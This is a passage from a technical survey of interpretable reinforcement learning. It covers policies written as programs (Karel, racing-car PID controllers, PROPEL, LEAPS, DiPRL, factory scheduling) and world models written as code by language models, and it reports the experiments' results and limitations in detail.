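The robot walks to the wall and adds a second marker wherever it finds one on the way. If "put" is changed to "pick", the robot removes the markers instead. No program lies halfway between these two, so, as with trees, gradual adjustment doesn't work directly.

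The number of possible programs also grows very quickly with length. Karel's grammar allows 455 different statements with at most one control structure and one action per branch. There are about 207,000 sequences of two such statements and 94 million sequences of three, not counting programs with nested loops.

A Karel program also has a simple form of memory. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) point out in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that the program's internal state is the point it has reached in the code. To predict the robot's next action, a reader therefore needs to know that point as well as what the robot perceives.

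### A program that drives a racing car

The racing language is quite different, because driving needs exact amounts of steering and acceleration. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs to drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. This is one of the programs they found for acceleration, rearranged to avoid repetition:

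```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - RPM now)
             + 0.01  * (sum of (target - RPM) over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM now)
```

`TrackPos` is the car's distance from the middle of the track and `RPM` is the engine speed, both on fixed scales. The first four lines set a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is very close to the middle. The rest is a PID controller, a standard engineering formula. Its first term speeds the car up when the engine is below the target. The second adds a small correction if the engine has been below the target for a while, and the third resists sudden changes.

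Suppose `TrackPos` is 0.0005 and the last five engine speeds were 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40. The target is then 0.44, and the terms are:

- 3.97 × (0.44 − 0.40) = 0.159
- 0.01 × (0.08 + 0.07 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.04) = 0.003
- 48.79 × (0.39 − 0.40) = −0.488

The acceleration is −0.326. The program eases off even though the engine is still below its target, because the speed is rising fast. If the engine had stayed at 0.40 for all five readings, the last term would be zero and the acceleration would be 0.161.

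A reader can work out what each part of the program does, but not why the targets are 0.44 and 0.40. The "if" may matter less than its position at the top suggests. `TrackPos` runs from −1 to 1, so the condition covers only a thousandth of its range. On the easier of two tracks, the best programs with and without an "if" had almost the same lap time.

Verma and colleagues formally proved that this program's output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 if the sensors stay within their normal ranges. They admit that this bound isn't very useful in TORCS, which cuts off extreme values anyway. They also proved that the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings.

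### Imitating a network

Verma and colleagues found this program with neurally directed program search. A person first writes a sketch, which is a restricted grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. For the car, the sketch allowed PID controllers and "if" statements that switch between them. The search then works as follows:

1. Deep reinforcement learning trains a network to drive, and the algorithm records the network's observations and actions over a lap.
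2. The algorithm lists program shapes that the sketch allows, tunes the constants in each to imitate the network, and keeps the program that earns the most reward in the simulator.
3. As in DAGGER, the current program drives a lap, and the algorithm records what the network would have done.
4. The algorithm tries programs with a similar shape, shorter ones first, tunes their constants, and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. It then returns to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

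Verma and colleagues tested how much each part contributed by leaving it out. The table gives lap times in seconds, and a dash means the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| Full method | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| No "if" statements | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| No network to imitate | 127.1 | – |
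| No laps driven by the program | – | – |
| No sketch | – | – |

Imitation is an easier goal than reward because it scores each action separately, while the reward depends on the whole lap. But the program was much slower than the network on Aalborg, the harder track. The sketch was also essential, so part of the solution came from a person who already knew that PID controllers suit cars.

### Improving the program and the network in turn

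Nobody trains the network in this method to be easy to imitate, and its best tricks may have no equivalent in the language. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this in PROPEL by returning to the program again and again. PROPEL starts with a program π and adds a small neural correction f:

combined action = π(s) + λf(s)

Here λ is a small number that limits the correction. Reinforcement learning trains f while the program stays fixed. A search like the one above then looks for a new program that imitates the combined policy, a step called projection in PROPEL. The new program replaces π, and the process repeats with a new correction. For example, if the program's acceleration in some state is 0.16 and the network's correction is 0.05, the next program should produce about 0.21 there. Because the network only makes a small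 correction to the program, the combined policy stays close to something the language can express.

Verma and colleagues prove that errors in the projection don't build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which may well not hold for driving, so their experiments are more important. They trained each method 25 times on five tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets.

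| Track | Starting program | Network | Neurally directed search | PROPEL, program | PROPEL, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
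| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than those from neurally directed search on every track and crashed much less often. However, PROPEL started from a handwritten PID controller that was very slow but never crashed, and the network had no such starting point. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks, so some of its reliability comes from the handwritten controller.

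PROPEL also found almost the same program for acceleration, but with targets of 0.45 and 0.39 and an "if" condition that covers a band eleven times as wide.

### A continuous map of programs

These methods rely on sketches that limit the program's shape. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted to search the whole Karel language using only the reward. Their system, LEAPS, first learns a continuous space of programs. They generated 50,000 random programs and used 35,000 of them to train an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a program. Because programs such as "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" look different but have the same effect, the training also compares what programs do. This aims to make nearby lists of numbers produce similar behaviour.

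To solve a task, LEAPS samples many lists, decodes them into programs, and runs the programs. It then shifts its sampling towards the lists whose programs earned the most reward, and repeats. The table gives average returns, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Network | VIPER tree | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Solve a maze | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
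| Visit four corners | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Clean a house | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Collect every marker | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Loops explain much of the difference between LEAPS and VIPER on the stairs, where the robot only has to repeat four actions. Compared with the network, LEAPS did worst at collecting every marker. A program that Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand for this task was longer and more complex than most of the random programs used to train the decoder, so the decoder had little training on programs like it.

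They also asked people to improve some of the weaker programs by hand. Three edits raised the reward by 97% on average, and five raised it by 125%. This is direct evidence that people can use such programs, though the acknowledgements name only three participants.

The learned space may not have been necessary. Carvalho and colleagues searched the programs directly with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods. It starts with a random program and makes variations by replacing a randomly chosen piece with a new one generated from the grammar. If a variation earns more reward, the search moves to it, and if none does, the search stops. Hill climbing matched or beat LEAPS and a later hierarchical version of it on all ten tasks.

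Carvalho and colleagues found that searches in the learned space were more likely to get stuck at a mediocre program. This makes sense because LEAPS still has to turn each list of numbers into a program and run it, and a slightly different list can produce a program with a very different reward. Even if the space of lists is smooth, small steps through it may not gradually increase the reward.

Krishnan and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to write a Karel program one grammar rule at a time. It tried between 28 and 63 different programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278, and it scored about as well as LEAPS or better on five of six tasks. The count leaves out the 50,000 programs in the training data, and the comparison doesn't include hill climbing.

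### Programs with modes

Writing a policy as a state machine is another way to give it memory. The machine is always in one of a few modes, each with its own rule for acting, and it switches modes when some condition holds. For example, a car working its way out of a tight parking space drives forward until it is close to the car in front, then backward until it is close to the car behind. Halfway between them it should sometimes go forward and sometimes back, so a decision tree given only the current distances can't choose correctly. A state machine can, because its mode, "forward" or "backward", records which way the car was going.

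In 2020, Inala and colleagues introduced a method that learns such machines by imitating a teacher policy. Trivedi and colleagues object that the machines can grow with the square of the number of modes. Three modes have 6 possible switches between them, and ten modes have 90. A small machine is easy to draw and follow, but a reader of a large one would have to check many switching conditions.

### Training a mixture and keeping one program

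Search methods keep only a program's total reward and discard the rest of what happens when it runs. Another approach blends many programs into one smooth policy and trains it like a neural network. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, May 2026) does this for a language with only "if" and "else". Each program is a chain of tests, and each test compares a weighted sum of named measurements with zero.

The blend contains chains of different lengths, each with its own weight. During training, a test gives a probability of taking each branch instead of a definite yes or no. The probability of an action is a weighted average over all the chains, and gradients can improve the weights, tests and actions together.

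At the end, someone has to choose a single program. Suppose a chain with one test has a weight of 0.6 and a chain with two tests has 0.4. Keeping only the short chain throws away 40% of the policy that earned the reward. DiPRL avoids this by measuring how undecided the blend is:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the weight of each chain. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. DiPRL penalizes high values of H and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Hu and colleagues show that the discarded weight cannot exceed H, so little is lost by removing the other chains when H is low. Their proof doesn't cover the change from soft tests to definite ones.

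The table compares DiPRL with π-PRL, an earlier method that trains the blend, picks a program, and then trains that program further. The scores are averages over three runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Network (PPO) | π-PRL, blend | π-PRL, one program | π-PRL, retrained | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Pushing an object | −87 | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
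| Running over a hurdle | −780 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −657 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Picking one program seriously reduced performance in three of the four tasks, and retraining often failed to restore it. DiPRL produced the best single program in all four. The blend still did better in the maze, so committing to one program can reduce performance even when it happens gradually. Some scores varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 916 for the retrained hurdle program.

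DiPRL also got close to the network at lunar landing, scoring 260 to its 283. That is far better than the small trees trained by SYMPOL, although the experiments used different settings. On Cart Pole, DiPRL found a perfect program with a single test, which pushes the cart left if

−0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × speed − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × turning speed > 0

and right otherwise. This is short enough to use by hand, but it isn't obvious. If the cart is too far to the right, the formula favours pushing it further right. The push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then moves left to catch it. A reader has to know some physics to see this. Hu and colleagues leave tests of whether people understand the programs to future work.

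### Programs from a language model

Hill climbing starts from random programs, most of which are useless. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead start from programs that GPT-4 writes from a description of the robot and the task in ordinary English.

GPT-4 had seen far more Python than Karel, so Liu and colleagues had it write a restricted form of Python, which they converted into Karel. For the stair-climbing task, this raised the share of valid programs from 45% to 89%. They then used hill climbing to improve the best programs. The search began with 32 variations per step and gradually increased to 2,048, because they assumed that a good starting program might need only a small repair.

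The clearest gain came in DoorKey, where the robot has to find a marker in one room, which opens the way to another room, and then put that marker down on a second one. Earlier methods mostly got stuck at about half the full reward, even after trying a million programs. With GPT-4's starting programs, the search reached the full reward after about 500,000. In one example, GPT-4's program had separate stages for the two rooms but didn't move the robot around them properly. The search kept the stages and fixed the movements.

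Half a million programs is still a lot to test. Liu and colleagues ran each one on 32 versions of the task, or about 16 million runs in total. They also had GPT-4 revise its own programs after seeing their rewards or a record of what the robot did, but the programs stopped improving after about two rounds. GPT-4 was already an old model by 2026, so newer models may need less help from search.

### How deep should a program be?

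A deeper program can treat more situations differently, but a person has more to read. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, discuss this choice in ProRL, which they also presented in May 2026. It schedules work in a factory, where each job needs several machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish everything as early as possible. The program doesn't assign jobs itself. It chooses among five standard rules that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". Here is one program it found:

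```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    least operations remaining first
else:
    shortest processing time first
```

The five letter pairs stand for simple facts about the factory. For example, AM is the share of machines that are free. ProRL finds a program's structure by making random changes, as in hill climbing, and tunes the numbers separately for each structure. It does this without a neural network to imitate.

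Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much value the best program of a given depth d can lose:

loss ≤ constant × cᵈ

Here c, a number below 1, measures how evenly each test divides the possible situations. If c is 0.5, each extra level halves the limit. But a full program of depth d has 2ᵈ − 1 tests with six numbers each, which gives 18 numbers to read at depth 2, 90 at depth 4, and 378 at depth 6.

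They set the maximum depth at 4, following earlier work, because large programs are hard to understand. The formula is a theoretical limit, so it doesn't show that depth 4 is the best compromise. It also compares the program only with the best way of choosing among the five rules, and an ideal schedule might not follow any of them. Hu and colleagues used a language model to explain the program above, which suggests that weighted sums aren't easy to read even at depth 2.

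ProRL's programs performed well for their size. On standard problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, their schedules took 9.1% longer than the best known ones, compared with 17.0% for a network choosing among the same five rules and 6.5% for the best neural scheduler in the comparison. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules took only 1.0% longer than the best known ones and beat those of all the neural schedulers. However, ProRL trained a new program for each problem, using up to 10,000 practice schedules, so the results don't show that one readable program can run a factory whose orders change every day.

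### What the designer writes in advance

Each of these searches starts from a language that someone designed for the task, and that design largely determines which programs the search can find.

| Language | What people supply | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Named sensors, PID controllers, the form of the conditions | Which sensors to use, the constants, when to switch |
| Karel | Yes-or-no perceptions, five actions, loops | The order and nesting of the instructions |
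| DiPRL | Named measurements, tests on weighted sums | The number of tests, their weights, the actions |
| Factory scheduling | Five facts about the factory, five complete rules | Which rule to use and when |

A richer language makes the program shorter, but more of the behaviour comes from the language's designer. In the factory program, "shortest processing time first" is a single instruction, and a reader who doesn't know the rule has to look it up. With a poorer language, the search has to find more of the behaviour, and the language may be unable to express a good policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL's language has no loops and may therefore lead to a readable but inferior program.

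In the Karel simulator, the perception "front is clear" is always correct because the simulator stores the position of every wall. Trivedi and colleagues note that such perceptions can be difficult to provide on a real robot. There, another component, often a neural network, would have to work out from a camera image whether the way is clear. If that component was wrong, even a readable program could drive the robot into a wall.

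## What changes when the world model is written as code?

A program doesn't have to choose the agent's actions. It can instead describe how the environment responds to them, and leave the choice to a search. Such a program is a code world model, meaning a world model written as executable source code. Here is one for the four-cell grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0:

```
def step(column, row, action):
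    if column == 1 and row == 0:      # the goal
        return column, row, 1         # stay here, reward 1
    if action == "right": column = min(column + 1, 1)
    if action == "left":  column = max(column - 1, 0)
    if action == "up":    row = min(row + 1, 1)
    if action == "down":  row = max(row - 1, 0)
    return column, row, 0
```

Changing the code's limits from 1 to 99 would make it cover a 100-by-100 grid, whereas a list of predictions for that grid would need 40,000 entries. If a prediction looks wrong, a reader can find the line responsible, which nobody can do with MuZero's dynamics network.

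Programmers have always been able to write simulators like this by hand, but now a language model can write them too, as one did for TheoryCoder-2. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from using the language model itself as the world model to predict what will happen next. Predictions made by the code follow rules that a person can read, while predictions made by the language model come from a neural network again.

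### Writing, testing and repairing the model

WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, uses a language model to write a Python model of the environment from the agent's experience and to revise it when its predictions don't match what happened. It keeps many versions of the program and uses a partly random rule to choose which one the language model tries to improve next. A similar system from the same year used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the agent's moves.

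Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the idea to two-player games, including games with dice and hidden cards. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent plays five complete games with random moves and records them.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules in English and the recorded games. It writes Python functions that list the legal moves, produce the next state, give the reward and detect the end of the game.
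3. A program turns each recorded move into unit tests, which are small automatic checks. The code has to run without errors and reproduce the recorded state, the reward and which moves were legal.
4. When a test fails, the language model receives the error message and writes a new version. This continues until every test passes or the language model has had 500 attempts.
5. Tree search chooses each move by running 1,000 simulations in the finished code.

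Suppose that in a recorded game of Connect Four, a disc fell to the bottom of the third column. The test gives the code the position before that move and compares the code's prediction with the recorded position after it. If the code leaves the disc at the top, the test fails and reports the wrong prediction to the language model.

The programs needed few repairs when both players could see everything. On average, the language model needed two calls for Connect Four, about five for a new chess-like game and about 17 for backgammon. Lehrach and colleagues then checked the programs on 10,000 moves from other games, in which some players moved randomly and others used a planner with the true rules. In all five games with no hidden information, the programs predicted at least 99.9% of these moves correctly.

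### How well the planner plays

The main opponent was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it chose its moves directly after reading the same rules and recorded games. A second opponent ran the same kind of search on the game's true code. The table averages the results of playing first and second. Gemini won 8.5% of its matches on the larger tic-tac-toe board and none in the other four games. All the remaining matches, against either opponent, were draws.

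| Game | Beat Gemini | Gemini forfeited | Beat the true-rules planner | Lost to the true-rules planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tic-tac-toe on a larger board | 91% | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Connect Four | 100% | 1.5% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| New chess-like game | 100% | 94.5% | 33.5% | 30% |
| Backgammon | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 92.5% |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games tested, which included five with hidden information. But a player forfeits if it tries an illegal move, and the arena doesn't tell players which moves are legal. In backgammon and the chess-like game, Gemini lost mainly because it tried illegal moves. Avoiding them is a real advantage of code that lists the legal moves, but it isn't evidence of better strategy. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence, because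 Gemini almost never forfeited those games and still lost.

The backgammon result is harder to explain. The planner that used the programs lost more than nine games in ten to the planner that used the true rules, even though the programs had passed all their tests and predicted 99.93% of the later moves correctly. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good in every game, which doesn't fit this result.

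### Cards the agent cannot see

In a card game, the search can't start from the current state because the agent doesn't know which card the opponent holds. Suppose the deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and the agent holds the king, so the opponent has either the jack or the queen. The search runs some simulations with each card and averages the results across situations that look the same to the agent, so the agent chooses one move for both cases.

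In larger games, the agent needs a way to work out which hidden states are possible. Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write an inference function to do this. The function takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns a complete history of the game, including the deal and the opponent's hidden moves. The code world model then replays that history, and a test checks that the replay produces exactly what the agent saw.

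This test shows that the history is possible, but not that the function gives it the right probability. In the three-card game, a function that always gave the opponent the queen until the cards were shown would pass. The search would then never include the case where the opponent has the jack.

So far, the recorded games included the hidden cards, as if all the players had shown their hands afterwards, which Lehrach and colleagues call an open deck. With a closed deck, the recordings contain only what the agent saw and did. The tests can no longer compare the code's hidden states with the real ones, so they check only that the code runs without errors and that a history inferred from the agent's observations reproduces them.

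Nothing forced MuZero's latent states to match the real game either. In a code world model, the written rules keep the hidden states closer to the game, but a reader still can't be sure that they match. In Hand of War, a game invented for the study, the agent did better with a closed deck than with an open one. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that the language model was free to invent simpler hidden states, which would help the planner more than the reader.

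The planner's win over Gemini at gin rummy is weak evidence of skill, because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. Against a player that chose legal moves at random, the planner lost slightly on average. Even with an open deck and 500 attempts, the code got roughly a quarter of the test moves wrong.

### A model that passes every test and still loses

The tests in this method come from random games, but a planner mostly searches positions that good players reach. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a single-author preprint from July, Aguilar Martín (2026) asked whether a program could pass the tests and still be wrong about those positions.

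It didn't happen in small games with complete written rules. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a program that had passed the random tests with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect the search. This check amounts to formal verification, which is possible because tic-tac-toe is so small.

A rule can make the tests misleading only if it rarely comes up in random play but often matters in good play. Such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, every added rule with a strong effect on good players also decided at least 12% of random games. Aguilar Martín therefore designed one for the chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' study. Under this rule, if neither side has won after 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, the player with more pieces wins instead of drawing. This tiebreak decided 2.5% of random games but about half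 of the games between planners.

The language model received the rules without the tiebreak, along with a sample of random games. In 9 of 20 attempts, it wrote a program that passed every test, and none of those nine samples contained a game decided by the tiebreak. Programs like these were also at least 98% accurate on the positions their own planner visited, because the tiebreak affects fewer than 1% of those positions.

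The planner still loses because that small fraction includes the endings of many close games. A planner that predicts a draw at move 100 gains nothing by protecting its pieces just before then. To measure the effect of the missing rule alone, Aguilar Martín used a handwritten program that was correct except for the tiebreak. Over 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules, a planner using this program averaged 0.404, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two planners with the full rules gave a baseline of 0.495. The 95% intervals, 0.384 to 0.424 and 0.475 to 0.515, don't overlap.

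The nine programs from the language model did worse, scoring 0.345, which is 0.154 below their baseline. They probably had other small faults, since even the programs written from complete rules scored slightly below the baseline.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose a random game triggers the missing rule with probability r, which Aguilar Martín calls its rarity. A single game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. The expected harm is therefore

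harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

The play cost is how much the agent's average score falls if the rule is missing. For the tiebreak it is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. With a rarity of 2.5%, 20 test games miss the rule about 60% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.055. With 100 games, they miss it about 8% of the time, and the harm falls to 0.007. (The preprint's own table uses a rounder cost of 0.12, which gives slightly higher figures.)

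These figures are averages over cases where the tests catch the omission and cases where they don't. If the tests miss it, the agent loses the full 0.091, regardless of the number of games.

More random games help only if the rule isn't too rare. A rule that came up in one random game in a thousand would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 test games. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 games. The formula also holds only if good players reach the rule equally often however rare it is in random play, which was roughly true for the tiebreak but needn't be true elsewhere.

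A better solution is to test the program on games between good players. Aguilar Martín shows this with a small invented game called Beacon, in which each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. On each turn, the player's type determines which move is safe, and any other move loses at once. After eight turns each, the players guess each other's type, which their moves have already revealed. Good players always reach the final guess, but two random players reach it only about once in 65,000 games.

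A handwritten inference function gave the wrong type at the final guess and was correct everywhere else. It passed tests from 2,000 random games, but the agent that used it lost all 1,200 of its games. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game between good planners, the tests detected the error. However, those planners used the true rules of Beacon, and people often learn a world model because they don't have the true rules. They could still record the agent's own games in the real environment and test the code on those.

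### Rules that nobody wrote down

A language model may fail to add a missing rule even when tests reveal the gap. Aguilar Martín gave it 54 real examples of the tiebreak and 12 rounds of repair, but it never added the rule. In another test, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's own, yet all 12 final programs still lacked the tiebreak. Nine of them were correct in almost every other respect. When the written rules included the tiebreak, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

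Aguilar Martín concludes that the language model translated the rules rather than inferring them. This may depend on the set-up, because the incomplete rules implied that the game was a draw, which the examples contradicted. In a small check, Claude Sonnet identified the mismatch but kept the draw because it "already matched the specification". The larger experiments all used models from the GPT-5 family.

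*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write world models for Atari games as code, based on recorded play. The language model receives lists of objects instead of raw images, along with a file that describes the objects, the actions and fixed features such as walls. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of ladders, ropes and moving enemies, the finished program correctly predicted the result of 48.7% of the actions that the agent chose, compared with 0.3% for an earlier system. The test is strict, since the player's predicted position must be exactly right after eight frames. Even so, a reader could understand every line of the program and it would still mispredict about half of the agent's actions.

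### When a written description works as well

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do, how the game works and what the goal is. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), another single-author study from July, tested whether a code world model helps an agent play these games.

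The study compares four versions of one agent, which is a language model that can write and run programs:

- The text version keeps a written description of the game.
- The code version must also maintain a runnable model of the game and a planning program.
- The simplified version also receives regular instructions to replace special cases in its code with general rules.
- The replay version must do all of this and reproduce every recorded screen exactly. It starts with a fixed structure for the code and programs that find mismatches.

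The table gives average scores on the 25 public games, where 100 is the maximum.

| Language model and reasoning effort | Text | Code | Simplified | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The code requirement alone did not reliably improve scores. The text version scored higher in both GPT-5.5 settings, and the two versions were almost equal with GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The text version could also write short throwaway programs when needed, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent without any code would perform.

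The replay version scored highest in every setting, beating the simplified version by 0.6 to 8.6 points, but it used about two to three times as much computation as the text version. The replay checks may not explain the whole gain, because this version also had the fixed code structure and the extra programs. The choice of language model and reasoning effort usually affected scores more than these differences between versions.

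In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, the replay version completed all 183 levels at both effort settings and scored about 99. The text version scored 92.3 at the lower setting, leaving five levels unsolved. At the higher setting, it completed every level, scored 96.0, and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The replay version took even fewer actions but used more than three times as much computation as the text version.

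These results warrant caution because the public games were available before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released, so either model could have seen them in training. Rodionov didn't test the agents on unseen games. Each version also played each game only once per setting, and luck can affect the scores a lot. For example, with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the replay version scored 4.8 on one game where it scored between 48 and 100 in the other three settings.

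Still, these results weaken the argument that agents need code world models to perform well. An English description can also be easier to read than code. The strongest argument for code is that anyone can run it on recorded play to find where it is wrong, which isn't possible with an English description.

### What a reader can check

In Lehrach and colleagues' agent, a person can read the rules for legal moves, the effects of each move, the rewards and the inference function. To estimate the values at the ends of the search, the agent plays ten random games from each new position or uses a short function that the language model wrote, rather than a neural network. A reader could trace such a value back to the rules, unlike the unexplained 0.33 in the MuZero example.

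In practice, nobody would do this for a whole decision, because with 1,000 simulations and ten random games for each, the search can play up to 10,000 random games before a single move. That makes it no easier to follow than AlphaZero's search. Lehrach and colleagues also trained neural policies inside their code models. These policies act without a search, so the resulting agents combine a readable world model with an opaque decision rule, as Dreamer would if its world model were written as code.

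The language model is opaque too, but this matters less in Lehrach and colleagues' system, where it plays no part in choosing moves once the code is finished. A reader can judge the program without knowing why the language model wrote it that way. In Rodionov's agents, the language model chooses every action. In the code versions it is instructed to plan with the code, but nothing enforces this, so a particular move may have had little to do with the code, even if the code models the game perfectly.

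Reading the code could help most with mistakes like the missing tiebreak. Someone who knew the full rules might notice that the code gives a draw at move 100, even if no test had reached that point, and could fix it by adding a few lines. But a reader who had only the incomplete rules would miss the mistake, because the code matches those rules.

These experiments don't show whether people would notice such a mistake. Lehrach and colleagues and Aguilar Martín measured accuracy and results in play, and Rodionov's study had no human participants. The tiebreak would make a good test, because researchers could give people the complete rules and the faulty program, then measure how many find the mistake and how long they take.

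## Where do the symbols come from when the agent sees pixels?

VIPER's Pong tree received the coordinates of the ball and paddle, and the code world models received complete board positions. A screen or a camera supplies only pixels. Kohler and colleagues point out in their 2024 workshop paper that readable Atari policies need objects as inputs, so something has to find and name the objects first.

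### Memory, detectors and language models

The most reliable source is the simulator. An Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, and a game has to keep track of its objects there. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out how 44 games do this. They had people and trained agents play while a colour filter tracked the objects on the screen, and they looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also altered bytes to see what changed in the picture. OCAtari uses the results to read each object's type, position, size and colour from memory.

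No neural network is involved, so little is opaque. A wrong decoding rule gives the policy a wrong position, but a person can find and correct the rule. The list can still mislead. It may include blinking or hidden objects, which gives the agent information that a human player can't see. It also leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, because the memory holds little or no information about it, so a tree could test the distance to every ghost but not whether a wall is in the way. The method also wouldn't work for a robot with a camera, which has no game memory to read.

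A neural detector works from the image alone. Delfosse and colleagues compared OCAtari with two detectors trained to find objects without labels, counting an object as found if its reported position was off by no more than five pixels. Across seven games, the average F1 score was 0.939 for OCAtari and 0.773 and 0.315 for the detectors, which did poorly on objects only a few pixels in size. How a detector finds an object remains opaque, and it passes wrong positions to the policy in the same form as correct ones.

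A language model can supply the concepts that describe the objects. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, had GPT-4o write predicates for Atari games, along with Python functions that calculate how true each one is. In Seaquest, the submarine game, "the oxygen is empty" could have this function:

truth = 1 / (1 + e^(−(oxygen − α)/γ))

With the invented values α = 20 and γ = −5, the truth value is 0.88 when the oxygen level is 10 and about 0.002 when it is 50. If γ were +5, the rule's wording would still be "go up if the oxygen is empty", but the rule would apply when the tank was full. Anyone can check the function, although nobody can see why the language model chose a predicate. The objects came from OCAtari in these experiments, so an error in the oxygen reading would affect the function's output and therefore the rule.

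### Objects, then relations, then a tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted an idea from image classification. A concept bottleneck model first turns an image into concepts that people have named, and then makes its prediction from those concepts alone. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

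1. An extractor lists the objects and their properties. The experiments used OCAtari for this.
2. Functions written by people calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from these relations and properties.

To get the tree, the researchers train a small neural network on the same concepts with PPO and distil it with VIPER.

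The second step matters because an ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a threshold. To tell whether the ball is above the paddle, it would need many tests on the two heights but only one on their difference. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees got worse in six of nine games. The neural versions got noticeably worse in only one, since a network can calculate differences itself.

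SCoBots roughly matched or outperformed networks trained on pixels in all nine games. However, the pixel networks scored much higher in older, more predictable versions of some games than in the versions used for this comparison. In Kangaroo, they scored 13,297 in the older version and 790 in the newer one.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. A SCoBot with access to all the objects averaged 17.2 out of a possible 21, so nothing in its score suggested a problem. But when the researchers traced one decision through the agent's decision tree, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

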